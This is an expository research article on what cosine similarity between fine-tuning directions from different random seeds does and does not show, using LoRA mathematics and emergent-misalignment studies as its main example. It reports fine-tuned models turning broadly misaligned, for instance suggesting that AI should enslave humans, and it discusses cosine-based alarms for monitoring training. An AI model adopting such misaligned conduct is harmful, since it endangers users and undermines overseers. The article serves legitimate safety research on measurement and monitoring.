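# Cosine similarity between fine-tuning directions from different random seeds, and what it shows about convergence

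## The question and the concepts it needs

Fine-tuning is further training of a language model after its main, general training. It changes the model's weights, the stored numbers that determine its computation, and therefore its activations, the intermediate values it computes as it processes text. Researchers can summarise either change as a vector, a long list of numbers, and compare the vectors from two fine-tuning runs by the angle between them. The usual measure is cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles.

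When several fine-tuning runs of a model each yield a vector, and the cosines between those vectors are high, people often conclude that the model converges on one solution, meaning that training produces the same internal change despite random differences between runs. This conclusion matters for monitoring training. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) describes work by Fierro and Roger that uses the cosine between a model's weight changes and a known "misalignment direction" as an alarm during training, before anyone has questioned the model. An alarm calibrated on one run is useful on the next only if both runs change the weights in the same direction.

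The word "converges" is ambiguous because people use it whether several runs differ in their random seed, their training data or the model they start from.

### Fine-tuning and LoRA

Full fine-tuning lets every weight move. The change it produces is therefore as large as the model itself: for GPT-3, 175 billion numbers. Much of the research on open models uses a cheaper method, low-rank adaptation or LoRA, which Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, introduced. A language model consists largely of weight matrices. LoRA leaves each original matrix W frozen and trains two thin matrices, B and A, whose product it adds to W:

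W′ = W + (α/r) · BA

If W is a d × k matrix, then B is d × r and A is r × k. The weight update, which is the fine-tuned weights minus the original ones, is (α/r)·BA, where the rank r is small and α is a constant that sets the update's scale. For a 5,120 × 5,120 matrix W and a rank of 32, B and A together contain about 328,000 numbers, compared with 26 million in W.

Hu and colleagues initialize A with random Gaussian numbers and B with zeros. *MAP* (2025) gives the Kaiming distribution, which scales the random numbers to the size of the layer, as the typical choice for the random matrix. Since B is zero, BA is also zero, and every run starts as an exact copy of the original model, whatever its seed. But the seed determines the initial A, which determines which updates training can reach in its first steps.

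### The residual stream and the cosine

Before comparing activations, a researcher has to choose a layer to read them from, or a rule for averaging over layers. In a transformer, the architecture behind current language models, each token (a word or piece of a word) first becomes a vector, called its embedding. Each layer then takes the current vector as input and adds its own output to it. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls the sum of the embedding and all layer outputs so far the residual stream. Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, an open model that recurs in this literature, has 48 layers and a residual stream 5,120 numbers wide, so one token yields a 5,120-number vector at each of 48 depths.

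Two kinds of vector come from the residual stream. The activation shift is the fine-tuned model's mean activation minus the original model's mean activation on the same text. The misalignment direction is a single fine-tuned model's mean activation on its misaligned answers minus its mean activation on its aligned ones. We use "difference direction" to mean either of these vectors or the weight update, scaled to length one.

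For two vectors u and v the cosine similarity is

cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (‖u‖ ‖v‖)

where u · v is the sum of the products of matching entries and ‖u‖ is the length of u, the square root of the sum of its squared entries. Suppose that two runs give the shifts (2, 1, 0) and (2, 0, 1). The products add up to 4, each length is √5, and the cosine is 4/5 = 0.8, an angle of about 37 degrees. Multiplying one of the vectors by ten changes nothing, because length drops out of the formula. Deleting the first entry from both changes everything: what remains is (1, 0) and (0, 1), with a cosine of 0. The two runs had one large entry in common and otherwise no overlap at all. If any fine-tune of the model would have produced that entry, the 0.8 is a poor guide to what these particular runs learned.

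### What a seed controls

A random seed is the number from which a program's random-number generator starts, and it fixes every random choice that follows. In a LoRA run, the seed can affect the starting values of A, the order of the training examples, and dropout, which switches off randomly chosen activations at each training step. Chance also enters after training, when the researcher has the model write answers, because at the usual settings the program draws each next token at random from the model's probabilities. A misalignment direction is an average over such answers, so some of the difference between two directions may come from this sampling rather than from training.

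Studies often vary only some of these. Schreiber and Goldstein trained their LoRA adapters without dropout, so their seeds could not affect training through dropout. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) compares GPT models, fine-tuned on all weights through OpenAI's interface, with Qwen models fine-tuned by LoRA, and only the Qwen runs have a matrix A to initialise. Two papers that both report using three seeds can therefore have varied quite different things. A high cosine between runs that started from the same A and differed only in data order supports a narrower claim than a high cosine between runs that differed in both.

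The best-known evidence that these choices matter predates LoRA. In *Fine-Tuning Pretrained Language Models* (2020), Dodge, Ilharco and colleagues fine-tuned BERT, an earlier language model, 2,100 times on four classification tasks. They varied only the seed for the starting weights of the new final layer, which made up 0.0006% of the parameters, and the seed for data order. On the three smaller tasks, they ran every combination of 25 initialisations and 25 data orders. In one of these tasks, the model had to judge whether two sentences paraphrase each other. The standard deviation of its validation score was 0.061 over all runs. It averaged 0.058 among runs with the same initialisation and 0.059 among runs with the same data order, so fixing either seed removed hardly any of the spread. Some runs failed, doing little better than always predicting the most frequent label.

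Dodge and colleagues, however, measured scores, not the directions of weight updates. Two runs can reach the same accuracy through different updates, and a small difference between two updates can make a borderline run fail. Their result is a reason to vary initialisation and data order separately when measuring cosines, but it does not predict what the cosines will be.

### Emergent misalignment

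Many of the cosines in dispute come from work on emergent misalignment, broadly harmful behaviour that appears after fine-tuning on narrow harmful data. Jan Betley and colleagues reported it in 2025, and Nature published the study in January 2026. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding tasks in which the assistant's answers contained security holes that the user had not asked for and the assistant did not mention. According to laSexta's *Los humanos deberían ser esclavizados por la IA*, a Spanish news report on the Nature paper, the fine-tuned model wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time. It also gave misaligned answers to about 20% of questions unrelated to code, including the suggestion that AI should enslave humans, while the original GPT-4o gave none.

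According to Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, Betley and colleagues found the 20% rate on eight selected questions and a 6% rate on 48 questions that they had fixed in advance. Schreiber and Goldstein add that the eight were chosen afterwards because they showed interesting behaviour. Pulzo's *Investigan el comportamiento de la IA por sugerir matar maridos* reports a rate of 50% for the newer GPT-4.1 alongside the 20% for GPT-4o, so the 50% presumably comes from the same eight questions and would be lower on the 48.

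Betley and colleagues also ran a control that shaped how people interpreted the result, in which they kept the insecure code but rewrote the requests so that the user wanted it for teaching purposes, such as a security course. The broad misalignment largely disappeared on the standard questions, which suggests that the implied intent matters and that the code alone is not enough. But Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) later found, in *Conditional misalignment*, that GPT-4.1 showed significant misalignment after the educational fine-tune when the test prompts contained cues from the training prompts, such as a statement that the task was educational. In Nadaf's runs on Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, educational code led to, if anything, more misalignment than insecure code. On the eight questions, 4.5 to 8.0% of answers were misaligned after educational code, compared with 1.8 to 5.2% after insecure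 code. Researchers should therefore check that an educational run is harmless before using it as the harmless comparison for a difference direction.

Datasets other than insecure code also produce the effect. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, reproduced it in GPT-4o with 44 test prompts and a stricter grader, then fine-tuned the model on wrong answers in eight other domains, from health and law to car maintenance and mathematics. Each of these datasets made the model broadly misaligned, to a similar degree and more strongly than insecure code did. The similar behaviour raises the question of whether these different datasets also cause a similar change inside the model.

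Emergent misalignment does not appear reliably. Schreiber and Goldstein fine-tuned 12 open models on insecure and on secure code, with two seeds each, and scored the models' completions of 240 neutral sentence openings for alignment on a scale from 0 to 10. They counted a model as emergently misaligned when the insecure version scored significantly worse than the secure one. Two models met this test on both seeds and three on only one. For Llama-3.1-70B, the gap was 0.99 points with one seed, which was not significant, and 2.06 with the other, which was. This does not establish a seed effect, because one gap can be significant and the other not without the two differing significantly from each other. Still, it would be rash to assume that two seeds have produced the same behaviour, let alone the same direction, without testing both models.

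### Three meanings of "convergent"

The claim that fine-tuning converges can mean any of the following, and each calls for its own comparison.

| Claim | Held fixed | Varied | What bears on it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same data give the same direction under another seed | Base model, data | Seed | Cross-seed cosine |
| Different harmful data give the same direction | Base model | Data | Cross-dataset cosine |
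| Different base models arrive at the same direction | Data | Base model | Behaviour, or a fitted map between the models' activations; not a raw cosine |

Convergence across seeds means that repeating fine-tuning on the same dataset with a different random seed produces a similar direction. Even when the cosine similarity between seeds is high, each dataset could still have its own reproducible direction.

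A well-known claim in the emergent misalignment literature is that models trained on different harmful datasets learn similar directions. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026) traces this claim to Soligo and colleagues and disputes how far it extends. With only one run per dataset, a cosine between datasets is hard to interpret, whether it is high or low. Suppose a medical-advice run and a financial-advice run have a cosine of 0.6. If two medical runs with different seeds have a cosine of 0.95, the choice of data evidently matters. If they also reach only 0.6, the data may have made no difference, and seed and sampling could explain all of the difference between the two directions. A high cosine can also mislead when both runs used the same seed, because they may have started from the same random A, which could account for part of the similarity between their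 weight updates.

Convergence across base models is harder even to state in terms of cosines. Elhage and colleagues point out that the residual stream has no privileged basis, so rotating it and adjusting all the matrices that read from it and write to it leaves the model's behavior unchanged. But the rotation changes the coordinates of the model's misalignment direction, so the cosine between the original and rotated versions could take almost any value. A cosine between directions from fine-tunes of one base model has a clear meaning because the fine-tunes inherit the same coordinates. Two separately trained models share no such coordinates, and their residual streams may not even have the same width.

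Researchers can directly compare how different base models behave. *Persona-Model Collapse* reports that alignment fell after insecure-code fine-tuning in all four models it tested (GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, Qwen3 and Qwen3.5), based on 30 answers to each of the eight questions from Betley and colleagues. This shows that the models' behaviour converged, but not whether their internal changes have anything in common.

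## How a difference direction is computed and what a cosine between two of them means

The three kinds of difference direction come from different inputs, so the same two runs can have a low cosine between their weight updates and a high one between their misalignment directions. A reported cosine therefore means little unless the reader knows how the directions were computed.

### The weight update

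Computing a weight update requires only the saved weights. For a LoRA run, the update to each adapted weight matrix is s · BA, where s is α/r in ordinary LoRA and α/√r in rank-stabilised LoRA. A scale that both runs share does not affect the cosine. Nadaf rebuilt the updates of three published fine-tunes of Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct in this way, for the two matrices in each layer whose output goes straight into the residual stream.

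The comparison has to use the product BA, because many different pairs of B and A give the same product. Doubling B and halving A leaves the update unchanged, and so does mixing the columns of B in any reversible way and undoing the mixture in A. Two runs could therefore have identical updates but quite different A matrices. We can compute the dot product of two updates without writing out either update in full. It equals the sum of the entries of B₁ᵀB₂ after multiplying each by the matching entry of A₁A₂ᵀ, where ᵀ swaps rows and columns. At rank 32, both of these matrices are only 32 × 32.

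An adapter usually updates many weight matrices. To compare two runs, one can join each run's updates into a single vector and take one cosine, or take a cosine for each matrix and average them. The results can differ greatly. Suppose (our own example) that one matrix has an update of length 10 in both runs, with a cosine of 0.9 between them, and another has an update of length 1 in both runs, with a cosine of 0.1. The average is 0.5, but the cosine between the joined vectors is 0.89, because the larger update counts for much more.

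The weight update involves no sampling, so computing it twice for the same run gives the same vector. But it counts every change to a matrix equally, including changes that affect only inputs the matrix rarely receives.

### The activation shift

The activation shift is the mean of h_ℓ(fine-tuned) − h_ℓ(original), where h_ℓ is the activation at layer ℓ. Its value depends on the text given to both models, the token positions and the layer. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) used 10,000 samples of pretraining text unrelated to the fine-tuning data. It averaged the differences at the middle layer separately for each of the first five token positions, which gives five vectors per fine-tuned model.

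These vectors carried the topic of the training data. The researchers took a Qwen2.5-7B fine-tuned on risky financial advice, computed its shift on random text, and inserted that shift into a neutral prompt. The model's most likely next words then included "stocks", "options" and "investments". Two seeds trained on the same financial data would presumably both acquire this component, even if only one became broadly misaligned. A high cross-seed cosine between activation shifts could therefore reflect little more than a shared topic.

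*What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff et al., 2026) instead uses activations taken after the final layer while the models read training and evaluation prompts without any answers. It computes the shift in two ways, as a mean over all prompt tokens and at the last prompt token alone. The mean includes information from the whole prompt but can dilute it, while the last token often holds the information that matters most for the start of the answer. There is no reason to expect a cosine computed at the last token of a question to match one computed from the first five tokens of a random web page.

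The measured similarity also depends on the layer. Nadaf removed a common component from the activation shifts of the three published fine-tunes and computed a similarity index, which ranged from 0.84 to 0.94 across 24 layers. A researcher who picks the layer after seeing the results could raise the reported index by up to 0.1 through that choice alone.

### The misalignment direction

The misalignment direction comes from a single fine-tuned model. Haseeb and Tahir (2026), in *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, give a clear version of the recipe. They took 50 prompts, each with one misaligned and one aligned answer, and had the model read both answers. For each answer they averaged the residual stream over the answer's tokens, which gives mᵢ for the misaligned answer to prompt i and aᵢ for the aligned one. The direction is then

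v = (1/50) · Σ (mᵢ − aᵢ)

scaled to length one. Because they averaged within each answer first, a long answer counts for no more than a short one.

The choice of whose answers the model reads can affect the difference direction. Haseeb and Tahir fine-tuned Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct separately on three kinds of bad advice, about medicine, finance and extreme sports. All three models read the same answer pairs, which the medical model had generated and which had passed a review for alignment, coherence and meaning. This keeps the text constant, but the financial and sports models read answers they might never have generated, and Haseeb and Tahir acknowledge a possible bias. If each model reads its own answers instead, the text differs between models, so part of the difference between two directions may come from the answers' subject matter.

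Haseeb and Tahir also note that their direction may encode differences in content or style between the two sets of answers. Nadaf avoided this when extracting directions from the original Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct. The model read the same answer twice, once after an instruction describing the speaker as dangerously reckless and once after one describing the speaker as cautious. The answer's wording therefore cannot explain the difference, but the vector measures how the model responds to a description of the speaker, which is not quite what most studies mean by a misalignment direction.

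Many recipes add a judge, a second language model that scores the answers. *Persona Vectors in Games* (2026) extracts a direction for altruism from Qwen2.5-7B and uses GPT-4.1-mini to rate each answer from 0 to 100. It keeps a pair only if the answer meant to be altruistic scores at least 50 and its counterpart scores below 50. Such a filter gives a cleaner contrast, but when each seed's model writes its own answers, it also keeps different questions for different seeds and can leave very few answers. In Nadaf's insecure-code runs, only about 7 to 21 of the 400 answers per run were misaligned.

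Even the wording of the prompts can change the vector. In *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Braun (2025) studied steering vectors, which researchers compute by the same kind of subtraction and add to a model's activations to change its behaviour. Seven ways of building the prompts gave distinct directions for the same behaviour, but the vectors steered the model about equally well. Changing the contrast itself can yield an unrelated direction. In *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona*, Weckauff, Zhang and Andriushchenko (2026) report a preliminary analysis of six fine-tunes of Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct. In every model, the direction for harmful behaviour was nearly at right angles to the direction for the model's assessment of itself as misaligned.

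None of these choices turns the misalignment direction into a measure of what training changed. Let m and a be the original model's mean activations on the misaligned and the aligned answers, and suppose that fine-tuning shifts them by s_m and s_a. The fine-tuned model's misalignment direction, before scaling, is

(m − a) + (s_m − s_a)

If training shifts both by the same amount, the second bracket is zero and the direction is exactly the one the original model already had, however large the shift. The first bracket is identical for every seed as long as all the models read the same answers. In two dimensions, let m − a be (3, 0), and let two seeds add (0, 1) and (0, −1). Training pushed the two models in opposite directions, yet their misalignment directions, (3, 1) and (3, −1), have a cosine of 0.8. (The algebra and the example are our own.)

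Fine-tuning seems to move models along such directions to some extent. Haseeb and Tahir measured the cosine between the activations at the last prompt token, in layer 23 of 36, and each fine-tune's misalignment direction. The cosine was higher in the fine-tuned model than in the original by 0.076 for medical advice, 0.087 for finance and 0.073 for sports, and it rose on all ten prompts they checked. These figures are changes in a cosine, so they don't measure how much of the activation shift lies along the misalignment direction.

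### Extraction noise

Researchers compute an activation shift or a misalignment direction from a finite set of prompts and answers, so a different set would give a slightly different vector for the same fine-tuned model. This error is called extraction noise, and it does not come from the training seed.

Braun measured how quickly a difference vector converges as more questions are averaged. For each of 36 datasets of multiple-choice questions about behaviour, Braun ran Llama 2-7B-Chat on every question twice, once with the answer that matched the behaviour and once with the opposite answer. Braun took the difference between the layer 13 activations at the answer token and averaged it over 500 questions to get a reference vector. He then drew random subsets of 15 to 150 questions, 25 times for each size, and computed the cosine between each subset's vector and the reference. For most datasets,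 the cosine exceeded 0.9 at 100 questions and 0.95 at 150, although some datasets converged much more slowly than others.

These figures somewhat understate the noise, because the subsets came from the same 500 questions as the reference, and the reference is less noisy than any subset. We estimated the cosine between vectors from two separate sets of questions, assuming the questions are independent draws. For a dataset that only just reaches 0.9 at 100 questions, two sets of 100 would give a cosine of about 0.76. For one that only just reaches 0.95 at 150 questions, two sets of 150 would give about 0.86. With that much noise, two seeds that had learned the same thing could still show a cosine well below 0.9.

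The number of prompts alone does not determine the noise. Varshney (2026), in *Cosine Similarity Is Not Evidence*, derives what to expect when a researcher splits the prompts into two halves and computes a direction from each:

expected cosine ≈ δ² / (δ² + 4dσ²/n)

Here δ is the distance between the two class means, σ is the standard deviation of a single activation entry within a class, d is the width of the residual stream, and n is the number of prompts per class before the split. The term 4dσ²/n is the expected squared length of the noise in each half's vector. It grows with d and halves when n doubles.

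Varshney tested the formula on Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, with 256 harmful and 256 harmless prompts. Across six layers, the directions computed from the two halves of the data had cosines of 0.978 to 0.994, within 0.001 of the prediction. But harmful and harmless requests differ starkly in subject, so the distance δ between them is large. Misaligned and aligned answers to the same question may well be closer together. In one of Varshney's simulations, with a width of 4,096, 512 prompts per class and a δ of ten standard deviations, the cosine between halves was only 0.76.

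The cosine r between the halves gives the reliability of the full vector, meaning the cosine one would expect between two such vectors from separate full-size samples. Since the full vector rests on twice as many prompts, its reliability is higher than r:

R = 2r / (1 + r)

This is the Spearman–Brown formula. Halves with a cosine of 0.82 give a reliability of 0.90. *Accuracy of Noise Ceiling Estimators for Brain Scores* (2026) applies the same formula to brain data and averages over many splits, so the result does not depend on a single split.

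With a reliability for each run, one can correct the cosine between two runs. If their errors are independent, noise leaves the expected dot product unchanged but makes both vectors longer, so the cosine falls:

observed cosine ≈ true cosine × √(R₁ · R₂)

A true cosine of 0.95 between two runs with reliabilities R₁ = R₂ = 0.9 will appear as 0.95 × 0.9 = 0.855. Dividing the observed value by √(R₁ · R₂) recovers the 0.95. Psychologists call this the correction for attenuation and have used it for more than a century. It matters most when a cosine is low, since a cross-seed value of 0.6 is evidence against convergence only if each run's own reliability is well above 0.6.

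### When every seed reads the same text

The correction fails in a common design, where every seed's model is given the same prompts and answers. An unusual example then shifts all the vectors in the same direction, so their errors are correlated and can raise the cosine.

Varshney's main experiment shows how large the effect can be. He compared the original Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct with copies whose weights he had rounded to fewer bits, using the same 89 harmful and 89 harmless prompts for each. The cosine between the original's direction and the 8-bit copy's was 0.9999, while directions from separate halves of the prompts within the 8-bit copy had an average cosine of only 0.983. The first comparison still contained noise, but nearly all of it was common to both vectors. The cosine between the original and the 4-bit copy was 0.965. This was lower than the 0.980 between halves within the 4-bit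 copy, by about three times the spread over different splits. Varshney concluded that the coarser rounding had rotated the direction.

Adding correlated errors to the correction gives

observed cosine ≈ true cosine × √(R₁ · R₂) + c × √((1 − R₁) · (1 − R₂))

where c is the cosine between the two error vectors. (This extension and the following figures are our own.) With a true cosine of 0.95 and reliabilities of 0.9, fully shared errors raise the observed value from 0.855 to 0.955. Someone who then divides by 0.9 gets 1.06, an impossible cosine and a useful warning. Less reliable vectors are the more serious case. With reliabilities of 0.5 and a true cosine of 0.2, independent errors would give 0.1 and fully shared errors 0.6, so that most of an apparently respectable similarity would be noise.

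This does not count as error if the claim is only about how the models represent these 50 answer pairs, because the peculiarities of the pairs are then part of what the models have in common. But claims about convergence are nearly always more general, and for those it does count as error.

The remedy is to split the prompts into two halves, A and B, and never to compare two vectors from the same half. *Quantifying task-relevant representational similarity using decision variable correlation* (2025) corrects the similarity between two observers by dividing the geometric mean of the correlations across observers by that of the correlations within each observer, on the assumption that errors are uncorrelated. For two seeds, 1 and 2, the same idea gives

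true cosine ≈ √(cos(1A, 2B) · cos(1B, 2A)) / √(cos(1A, 1B) · cos(2A, 2B))

Suppose the two cosines across seeds are 0.78 and 0.80 and the two within seeds are 0.82 and 0.84. The estimate is 0.79/0.83, or about 0.95. Every vector comes from half of the prompts, so the Spearman–Brown step is unnecessary. Splitting the prompts cannot remove the part of a misalignment direction that all seeds inherit from the original model, because that part is the same for any choice of prompts.

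### What a cosine of 0.8 means

A simple model helps in reading the values that remain. Suppose that each run's difference direction consists of a part that all runs share and a part of its own:

uᵢ = √ρ · g + √(1 − ρ) · eᵢ

Here g is the shared direction, eᵢ is specific to run i, and the two are perpendicular unit vectors. The shared part of a run's direction has squared length ρ, and the run's own part has squared length 1 − ρ. If the runs' own parts are independent, they are nearly perpendicular too, since two random vectors of 5,120 numbers typically have a cosine within a few hundredths of zero. The dot product of two runs' directions then reduces to √ρ · √ρ, so their expected cosine is ρ.

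Each run's direction is closer to the shared direction than to any other run's, because the shared direction has no run-specific part. The table gives some values we calculated under this model.

| Cosine between two runs | Angle between them | Cosine of each run with the shared direction | Length of each run's own part |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 60° | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| 0.80 | 37° | 0.89 | 0.45 |
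| 0.90 | 26° | 0.95 | 0.32 |
| 0.95 | 18° | 0.97 | 0.22 |
| 0.99 | 8° | 0.995 | 0.10 |

The row for 0.8 matters because Li and colleagues report that Soligo and colleagues' cosines between different datasets were mostly above that value. At 0.8, the part specific to each run is still half as long as the shared part. Such directions can fairly be called similar, but they can still differ in ways that matter.

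Averaging the directions from several runs brings out the part they share, because the parts specific to each run partly cancel. With ρ = 0.8, the average of three runs has an expected cosine of 0.96 with the shared direction, and the average of ten has 0.99. This average, called the consensus direction, estimates what the runs have in common better than any single run does, although how far to trust it with only a few seeds is a separate question.

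The model does not identify the source of the shared part, which may be what the harmful data taught, the common component (whatever any fine-tune of the same model and format would produce), or errors from a common set of prompts. The run's own part contains both the real effect of the seed and independent extraction noise. If two directions each have a reliability of 0.85, a cross-seed cosine of 0.80 between them corresponds to a true cosine of about 0.94. Most of the gap between 0.80 and 1 is then noise, and the seeds hardly differ.

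The model also assumes that the runs scatter around one shared direction, which an average cosine cannot confirm. For example, four seeds could fall into two pairs, with cosines of 0.95 within each pair and 0.70 between them. The average over the six comparisons would be 0.78, almost the same as for four runs scattered evenly around a single direction. But training would have reached two distinct outcomes, perhaps because two of the models became broadly misaligned and the other two did not. Distinguishing these cases requires the full set of pairwise cosines alongside each model's behaviour.

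## What changing the seed does to weight updates and to activations

Two LoRA runs that differ only in their seed can end with almost orthogonal weight updates and still produce nearly the same outputs. Most of the difference between the updates comes from the randomly initialized matrix A, and it appears after a single training step.

### The first training step

Let G be the gradient of the loss with respect to a weight matrix W. G has the same shape as W, and each entry is the rate at which the loss changes as the matching entry of W increases. Plain gradient descent on all the weights would first move W a short way along −G.

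A LoRA run can only change A and B. *Geometry-Preserving Orthonormal Initialization for Low-Rank Adaptation in RLVR* (2026) writes out the two steps: gradient descent changes B in proportion to GAᵀ and A in proportion to BᵀG. Because B starts at zero, the first step leaves A alone and turns B into −ηGAᵀ, where η is the step size. Up to a constant, the weight update after one step is therefore

BA = −η · GAᵀA

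If both seeds compute the gradient on the same examples, G is the same for both and only AᵀA differs. Let A have r rows (the rank) and m columns (the width of the input that W receives). Multiplying by AᵀA then acts, up to scale, much like a projection onto r randomly chosen directions out of m. On average, such a projection keeps a fraction r/m of G's squared length, so the first update has a cosine of about √(r/m) with −G. Apart from this, the updates of two seeds have nothing in common on average, and the expected cosine between them is

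√(r/m) × √(r/m) = r/m

For a rank of 32 and an input width of 2,560, the expected cosine is 0.0125, an angle of 89.3 degrees. This derivation is our own, as are the ones below that build on it. Most real runs use Adam or AdamW, which rescale every entry's step to a similar size. The first step then depends only on the signs of the entries in GAᵀ, which multiplies the expected cosine by 2/π, reducing it to about 0.008.

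In the shared-direction model from the end of the previous section, −G is the shared direction and ρ is r/m. Because ρ is so small, averaging over a few seeds does little to recover −G. The average of three first updates has a cosine of only about 0.19 with −G, and it takes about 80 seeds to reach 0.71.

The mismatch lies mainly on one side of the matrix. Suppose that G is close to rank one, so that G = σ · uvᵀ, where v is the one input direction that matters, u is the one output direction, and σ is a number. The first update is then

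BA = −ησ · u(AᵀAv)ᵀ

The output direction is u for every seed. The input direction is AᵀAv, which depends on the seed because A is random, and the expected cosine between two seeds' input directions is only about r/m. Real gradients have more than one important direction, but output directions still agree more across seeds than input directions do, to the extent that a few directions dominate the gradient.

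### Why the outputs can still agree

The dot product of two weight updates equals the average dot product of their outputs on random noise that favours no direction. The cosine similarity between the updates therefore counts every input direction equally, but the inputs a matrix receives in practice lie mostly along a few directions.

In the rank-one case, for an input x of length one whose cosine with v is γ, the first update outputs a multiple of u proportional to the dot product of Av and Ax. Multiplication by a random matrix roughly preserves dot products, so in suitable units this multiple is the sum of a part common to all seeds, rγ, and a random error of about √r. The common part is therefore about √r · γ times as large as the error. At rank 32, it is almost three times the error for an input with γ = 0.5, but only about a tenth of the error for an input unrelated to v, with γ around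 0.02.

The weight updates from two seeds therefore have similar effects on inputs near v and different effects on inputs far from it. The matrix seldom receives inputs far from v, because G is a sum over training examples, each of which contributes its own input direction.

### How training A raises the cosine

From the second step on, B is no longer zero and A starts to move. Putting B = −ηGAᵀ into the step for A adds η²AGᵀG to it, which stretches A along v. Since v is the same for all seeds, the input directions of different runs drift towards each other. If training stretches A along v by a factor k, the expected cosine becomes

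k²r / (k²r + m)

With r = 32 and m = 2,560, stretching A along v by a factor of 2.5 gives a cosine of 0.07 between seeds, and a factor of 6.7 gives 0.36. The 2.5 stretch makes the cosine about six times what it would be with no stretch, but adds only 0.2% to A's squared length because v is just one of 2,560 directions.

In *Rethinking Parameter Sharing for LLM Fine-Tuning with Multiple LoRAs*, Ban and Ji (2025) fine-tuned LLaMA2-7B on a summarisation task and compared the LoRA matrices A and B near the start of training with their final versions. A had barely changed direction, while B had changed a great deal.

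### Two seeds on Qwen3-4B

Nikolich, Kiselev and colleagues (2026) test this account most directly in *Weight-Space Geometry of Offline Reasoning Training*. They trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct on solutions to mathematics problems written by a larger model, using rank-32 LoRA adapters without dropout on the four attention matrices in each of 36 layers. To check how far their results depended on the seed, they repeated the training with a second seed at three learning rates.

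With the same loss but different seeds, the weight updates had a cosine similarity of 0.07 at the lowest learning rate and 0.36 at the highest, a learning rate one hundred times larger. Across seeds, the most important output direction of the updates had a cosine similarity of 0.99, while the most important input direction had a similarity of only 0.07.

A nearly rank-one gradient would produce this pattern. The values of 0.07 and 0.36 are well above the 0.0125 expected after one step, so training must have brought the seeds closer together. Both the input-side cosine and the overall cosine rose with the learning rate, which is consistent with larger movements of A pulling the input directions together. These results come from a single pair of seeds on one model, so they don't show how much the values would vary between pairs.

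The learning rate also changed the direction of the update. Raising it tenfold with the seed fixed produced an update that had a cosine of about 0.55 with the original and was only about three times as long. Comparisons of direction across seeds should therefore use the same learning rate.

### Loss barriers between seeds

Nikolich and colleagues argue that the two seeds found the same solution in spite of their different weights. Their evidence is a test called linear mode connectivity. One mixes the two updates in varying proportions,

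W + (1 − t) · ΔW₁ + t · ΔW₂

and measures the loss as t goes from 0 to 1. If the loss rises well above its value at both ends, a barrier separates the two runs, and they have settled in different valleys of the loss. For the two seeds, the loss at the midpoint changed by only 0.004. The loss here was the model's average error per token in predicting the correct final answers to GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems.

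The absence of a barrier is weaker evidence for convergence than a barrier would have been against it, because rather different updates also pass the test. DFT, another loss in the study, gives less weight to tokens to which the model already assigns low probability. Its update had a cosine of 0.57 with that of ordinary supervised fine-tuning at the same seed, and there was no barrier between those two either. Small updates may pass almost automatically, because the loss is nearly a linear function of the weights close enough to the original model, and a linear function has no bump along a straight path.

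### What a shared seed does to a comparison

The main purpose of the Qwen3-4B study was to compare training losses from the same initial A. Ordinary supervised fine-tuning used every solution in the dataset, while RFT used only the correct ones. At a fixed seed, their updates had a cosine of 0.996 in the seed test and 0.977 in the main comparison. Changing the seed lowered the cosine between supervised fine-tuning updates to between 0.07 and 0.36, so the high cosines between methods do not show that both converge on one weight update regardless of seed. Nikolich and colleagues attribute part of the agreement between methods to the shared initialisation.

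The one-step formula explains the gap. If the gradients of two methods have a cosine of κ, their first updates have an expected cosine of about κ when both runs start from the same A, and about κ · r/m when each has its own A. A shared A removes the largest source of difference between independent runs, so similar gradients appear as nearly identical updates. It does not create similarity between gradients that have none. In the same study, online GRPO, which trains the model on its own fresh answers, had a cosine of just 0.025 with supervised fine-tuning despite the common seed.

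The same holds for runs on different data, so a high cosine between the weight updates from two harmful datasets may come largely from a shared A. With separate seeds, even two runs on identical data might have a cosine of only 0.07.

The A matrices of adapters trained on different tasks can be similar because they started from the same random numbers. Ban and Ji fine-tuned LLaMA2-7B separately on classification and on summarisation, with either the same seed or different seeds for A. The A matrices of the two tasks were highly similar when the seed was the same, but with different seeds they had little in common, even when both runs were on the same task. Earlier studies had mistakenly attributed this similarity to shared knowledge, which led several methods for training many adapters at once to keep a single A for all tasks. When the seeds differed, the B matrices resembled each other more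 than the A matrices did, which agrees with the finding that output directions stay similar when the seed changes.

### Why the average cosine is above zero

The r/m formula covers only the first step. In *Backbone-Specific LoRA Geometry*, Kawamoto, Watanabe and Kera (2026) prove a more general result about independent runs on one model and one task. They join the updates of all the adapted matrices into a single vector τ and simplify training by assuming that the gradient g keeps its initial value and that the steps are infinitely small.

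Under these assumptions, the approximate loss g · τ starts at zero and can only fall. It begins to fall immediately, because a random A has zero probability of missing the gradient entirely. Every run's update therefore has a positive component along −g, whatever its seed. Now scale each update to length one and let μ be the average of these unit vectors over all possible seeds. Since every one of them leans towards −g, μ cannot be zero. For two independent seeds, the expected dot product is simply the dot product of their averages, so

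expected cross-seed cosine = ‖μ‖² > 0

The equality holds for any training procedure if the runs are independent and their updates are nonzero. Only the claim that μ is nonzero depends on the simplified model. The quantity ‖μ‖² corresponds to ρ in the shared-direction model, and the consensus direction estimates the direction of μ.

Kawamoto and colleagues state the limits of their theorem. The average cosine is positive, but a particular pair of seeds may have a negative one. The theorem does not give the size of the average, and it does not cover the final updates from AdamW on the true, curved loss. The positive cosine comes from the first gradient, which all the runs share, and sharing that gradient is a much weaker property than reaching the same end point.

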